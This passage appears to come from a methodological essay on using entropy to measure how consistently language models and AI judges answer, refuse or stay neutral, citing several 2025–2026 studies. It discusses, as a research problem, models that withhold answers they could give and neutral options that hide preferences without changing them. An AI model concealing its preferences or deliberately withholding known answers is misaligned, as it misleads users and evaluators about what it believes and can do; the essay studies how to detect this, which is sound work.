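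This result gives some support to both readings of the GPT-4o experiment. Forced answers to the direct comparisons seem to have included many weak preferences that poorly predicted the model's choices in the dilemmas, and the neutral options filtered these out. But the choices in the dilemmas were also forced, and they matched the remaining preferences fairly well, so forced choices contain some signal.

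When the dilemmas also allowed neutral replies, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models because too few choices were left to rank the values reliably. The same problem can affect the direct comparisons. The 16 values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them makes only 12 choices, but linking all 16 values into one ranking takes at least 15. A low correlation in such a case is not evidence that the model's stated values and its choices conflict.

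### Refusals with low entropy

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) reports that models trained to decline unanswerable questions produce refusals with entropy as low as that of confident correct answers. Mason and Anand measured token entropy averaged over a single reply and did not sample repeated answers. They mention the problem with refusals as a limitation and give no separate figures for it. Their main tests used four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The paper is also inconsistent about whether invented answers have higher or lower token entropy than known facts, so its claims about entropy need checking on other data.

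The point about refusals very probably holds for repeated answers too, since ten refusals with the same meaning have a semantic entropy of 0.

Average token entropy and the entropy of repeated replies can differ if a model declines only some of the time. Suppose a model is equally likely to decline or give its usual answer, the first token determines which, and the other 19 tokens of either reply are almost certain. The average token entropy is then about 0.05 bits, but the entropy of repeated replies is about 1 bit.

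Mason and Anand point out that better training makes this problem worse. As models learn to decline when they should, more of the low-entropy replies are honest refusals, and entropy becomes less useful for detecting false answers. A person can usually recognise a refusal by reading it, so mistaking refusals for reliable answers is mainly a problem for software that uses only the entropy.

An honest "I don't know" should depend on whether the model can answer the question, but avoidance often depends on the topic. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* by Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), ChatGPT 3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B responded to 105 statements about US politics, 105 times each. ChatGPT took no clear position in 92.55% of its replies and Llama in 55.02%. Both models are old, so these rates are out of date, but they show how common avoidance can be on one topic. Ignorance is an unlikely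 explanation, because the task was to agree or disagree with the statements, not to recall facts.

Wachter and colleagues conclude that such models are less ideologically biased than earlier studies had suggested. This fairly describes what users usually saw, but it doesn't show that the models had no leaning. Only about 7% of ChatGPT's replies took a position, and those may not represent the positions it would have taken in the rest. Further training on liberal or conservative texts cut its avoidance to below 2%, but that training also introduced new leanings, so the retrained model's answers don't reveal the original's.

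### Spread within items and across items

Comparing two entropies can show whether a rater distinguishes between items or is merely steady. The within-item entropy is the entropy of each item's ratings, averaged over the items. The across-item entropy is the entropy of all the ratings pooled, with the same number of ratings from each item.

Suppose three raters score four essays of clearly different quality, many times each, on a five-point scale. One always gives a 3. Another always gives the four essays 1, 2, 4 and 5, in that order. The last picks one of those four scores at random every time.

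| Rater | Within items (bits) | Across items (bits) | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Steady 1, 2, 4 and 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Random 1, 2, 4 or 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

By the identity for pooled entropy, the difference is the information a rating gives about which essay it belongs to. Only the ratings from the steady rater with varied scores give any. This rater has the same within-item entropy as the one that always gives a 3 and the same across-item entropy as the random one, so both measures are needed to distinguish it from the other two.

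As with paraphrases, the test needs several ratings per item. Even with ten ratings per essay, small-sample bias would make the random rater appear to provide about 0.2 bits of information. Shuffling the ratings among the essays many times and recalculating the difference each time shows how large it would be by chance.

A large difference doesn't show that the ratings are right, since a rater that ranks the essays in reverse, or by their length, can have the same entropies. An across-item entropy of 0 doesn't always indicate a fault either, because the items may deserve the same rating. GPT-4o's neutral answers about human lives have the same entropies as the rater that always gives a 3, but many people would consider them correct.

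A model can give consistent ratings and also favour the middle of the scale. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) put questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey to ten models, 20 times each. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most consistent, giving the same rating every time on 76.9% of the questions it answered. Mistral Large did so on 66.0%. The researchers also found signs that these two models favour middle answers.

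Middle answers can make a model look representative as well as reliable. Wightman and colleagues scored agreement between models and people by the distance between their ratings. A model that always picks the midpoint is never more than half the scale away from anyone, so it scores above 0.5 with every respondent. Mistral Large and Claude Opus 4.6 had the second and third highest agreement scores, at 0.72 and 0.71, and their preference for the middle may explain part of that agreement. The researchers compared differences between social groups against a baseline, an imaginary model that always picks the midpoint. The same baseline would help in any study that scores models by how close their answers are to people's.

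### Judges stuck on one label

AI judges can have the same problem. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested how often 25 judges gave the same verdict when the instructions were reworded. A judge that answers "yes" to everything would get a perfect score on this measure. To check for such judges, the researchers calculated the entropy of each judge's outcomes across all the items in a task:

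| Task | Lowest (bits) | Median (bits) | Highest (bits) | Even use of all labels (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a statement correct? | 0.944 | 1.000 | 1.394 | 1.000 |
| How coherent is a summary, from 1 to 5? | 1.031 | 1.751 | 2.076 | 2.322 |
| Which passage is more relevant? | 0.981 | 1.052 | 1.541 | 1.000 |
| Which response is better? | 0.881 | 1.018 | 1.393 | 1.000 |

A judge that always chose the same label would have an entropy of 0, and none of the 25 judges came close to that. Magistral Small had the lowest entropy, 0.881 bits, which corresponds to a split of about 70/30 between the two labels. The right answer was A in exactly half of those comparisons, so this judge probably favored one position.

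Some values are higher than the entropy of an even split across the permitted labels because the calculation also counted replies outside those labels. A judge that often fails to give a valid verdict can therefore have high across-item entropy without judging well.

Accuracy alone might not have revealed a judge that was stuck on one rating. On the coherence task, a judge that always answered 4 would match the human rating for 34.8% of the summaries, while the best of the 25 judges matched it for 45.2%.

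Across-item entropy is useful only if the right answers vary. The researchers withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark in which the better candidate always came first. On that version, a perfect judge and one that always answered A would have given identical verdicts, with an entropy of 0. The current version shows each pair in both orders.

Random verdicts can also produce high entropy across items, but Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated identical prompts as well. The verdicts matched in 63% to 100% of cases, depending on the judge and the task, so some of the variation across items was noise. They warn against choosing a judge for its stability alone.

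### Counting refusals as their own category

How researchers count refusals can completely change an entropy figure. Suppose a model declines the same question ten times. The entropy is 0 if refusals are their own category, and it can't be calculated if they are left out. It is 1 bit under the rule that Scherrer and colleagues used for moral scenarios, and the maximum under the rule that Farquhar and colleagues used for biographies.

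Leaving refusals out is especially misleading when a model declines most of the time. If it declines nine times and gives one rating of 4, the entropy of the remaining ratings is 0 because there is only one. If refusals are counted as a category, the entropy is 0.47 bits, and the counts show that the model rarely answered.

Counting refusals as a separate category also distinguishes them from technical failures. In JudgeSense, Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the relevance of medical passages about COVID-19. Of its 1,000 replies, 583 were verdicts, 249 were refusals and 168 were in a form the software could not read. Counting all the missing verdicts as formatting errors would give a failure rate of 41.7%, but the rate was 22.4% among the replies that weren't refusals. On the same passages, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

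The items that a judge declines are rarely a random sample, so its verdicts on the rest may not represent how it would judge the full set. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore calculated lower and upper limits for the share of matching verdicts, assuming first that every pair of replies with a missing verdict would have disagreed, and then that every such pair would have agreed. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the medical passages, the share could be anywhere from 49% to 75%.

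If refusals count as their own category, a model that declines every item gets a perfect score for stability. Researchers should therefore report the refusal rate and the across-item entropy alongside the within-item entropy, so that readers can spot this. These measures don't show why the model declined, since ignorance, a safety rule and a provider's filter can all produce the same counts.

### Adding or removing a neutral option

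Asking the same questions with and without a neutral option tests whether a model has a preference that it doesn't usually express. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) did this for social bias by adding "Skip" or "Prefer not to answer" to questions with two options. When models still chose one of the original two, they favoured the same side about as strongly as when forced to choose, and their preferences rarely shifted by more than 5 percentage points. How often a model abstained was almost unrelated to how biased its answers were, so a high abstention rate is weak evidence that a model is unbiased.

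These results support the view that neutral options can hide preferences without changing them. But they don't transfer directly to the GPT-4o experiment, because GPT-4o chose the midpoint every time, which left no committed answers to compare with the forced ones.

Removing an option can also change answers for reasons unrelated to neutrality. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives an example based on the survey question "How important is family in your life?" With every option available, a model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. If the researcher removes "not at all important", which the model rarely chose, these might become 75% and 15%. The ratio between the two answers falls from 12 to 5, although removing a third option should not affect it. Any change after removing the midpoint could partly be this kind of effect. As a control, a researcher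 can remove a different rarely used option and see whether the answers change as much.

Removing the "I don't know" option from factual questions can help separate ignorance from avoidance. Suppose a model declines a set of questions with four options each, and the researcher then makes it choose. If it gets about 25% right, it was probably declining because it didn't know. If it gets 80% right, it was withholding answers it could give. A result in between is harder to interpret, because a model with partial knowledge has good reason to decline and will still guess better than chance.

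A rating scale can also include more than one way of not choosing. A midpoint can mean that two things are equal, that the answer depends on something, or that the respondent doesn't know, and people don't always distinguish between these meanings. *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found no significant difference between people setting a slider to its midpoint and clicking "I don't know", but the statistical evidence was weak and does not rule out a difference. Wachter and colleagues argue that a middle category is no substitute for an explicit option not to answer.

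Offering "equal", "I don't know" and "prefer not to answer" as separate options makes a model's neutral replies easier to interpret. But the option a model chooses may not reflect why it gave a neutral reply, because training may have taught it to prefer one option in all cases.

### Including items with known answers

A researcher can check whether a model gives neutral replies automatically by including a few items for which a neutral reply is clearly wrong. In the GPT-4o experiment, the model could be asked to compare saving 1,000 people in one country with saving one person in another, on the same five-point scale. If it still chose "No preference", its neutral answers about equal numbers of people would mean very little. If it favoured saving the 1,000, they would be better evidence that it treats the countries equally. A researcher could test an AI judge in the same way with a page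 of random words and an excellent essay.

Testing whether refusals are reliable requires both answerable and unanswerable control questions. Mason and Anand used 100 questions with known answers and 100 that nobody could answer, such as questions about invented people or future events. Suppose one model declines 90 of the unanswerable questions and 5 of the answerable ones, while another declines 90 of each. If both models always repeat their replies, the entropy is 0 on all 200 questions for both, even though only the first model's refusals depend on whether the question can be answered.

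Control items can also expose wrong answers that a model repeats consistently, which the other checks miss. They work best when they resemble the real items. A model may answer every question about capital cities and still avoid all political ones, so capitals are a poor control for a political survey. For moral questions, clear scenarios like those of Scherrer and colleagues are better controls.

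A model that passes such a test may have learned only to take a position on clear cases and avoid one on everything else, so passing doesn't prove that the model weighed the arguments before giving a neutral reply to a disputed question.

### High entropy from answering and declining

Evasion can also produce high entropy. If a model gives an essay a 4 in five replies and declines to rate it in the other five, the entropy is 1 bit, even though its ratings never vary. The entropy is also 1 bit if a model answers "Equal Preference" half the time and "Depends" the other half, without ever taking a position.

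The identity for pooled entropy shows how much each source contributes:

entropy of all replies = entropy of answering or declining + share answered × entropy of the ratings given

Suppose ten replies consist of five refusals, three 4s and two 2s. The split between refusals and ratings has an entropy of 1 bit. The ratings have an entropy of 0.97 bits and make up half of the replies, so they add 0.49 bits, for a total of 1.49 bits.

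The survey by Wightman and colleagues shows how much these patterns can differ. The table covers the 45 questions that every model answered at least once. It groups refusals with replies that contained no valid rating.

| Model | Replies without a rating | Questions with some ratings and some missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.8% | 9 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5, high reasoning effort | 11.4% | 28 |
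| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 0.2% | 1 |

Overall, Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Medium 3.5 failed to give a rating about equally often. Claude's missing ratings were concentrated on nine questions, where they made up about 59% of its replies, while Mistral's were spread over 28 questions, where they made up about 18%. Someone who asked Claude one of those nine questions once would have had a roughly even chance of getting a rating.

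DeepSeek V4 almost always gave a rating, but it gave the same one every time on only 15.1% of the questions. Its high entropy therefore came from changing its rating rather than declining to give one.

The split can't show why a model declines on some runs and not on others. Its training may have left it close to the boundary between answering and refusing, or the software that extracts the ratings may have missed some. Reading a sample of the replies without ratings can rule out an extraction error. Rewording the question may also help, because Bellibatlu and colleagues found that a change of wording alone can determine whether a judge answers.
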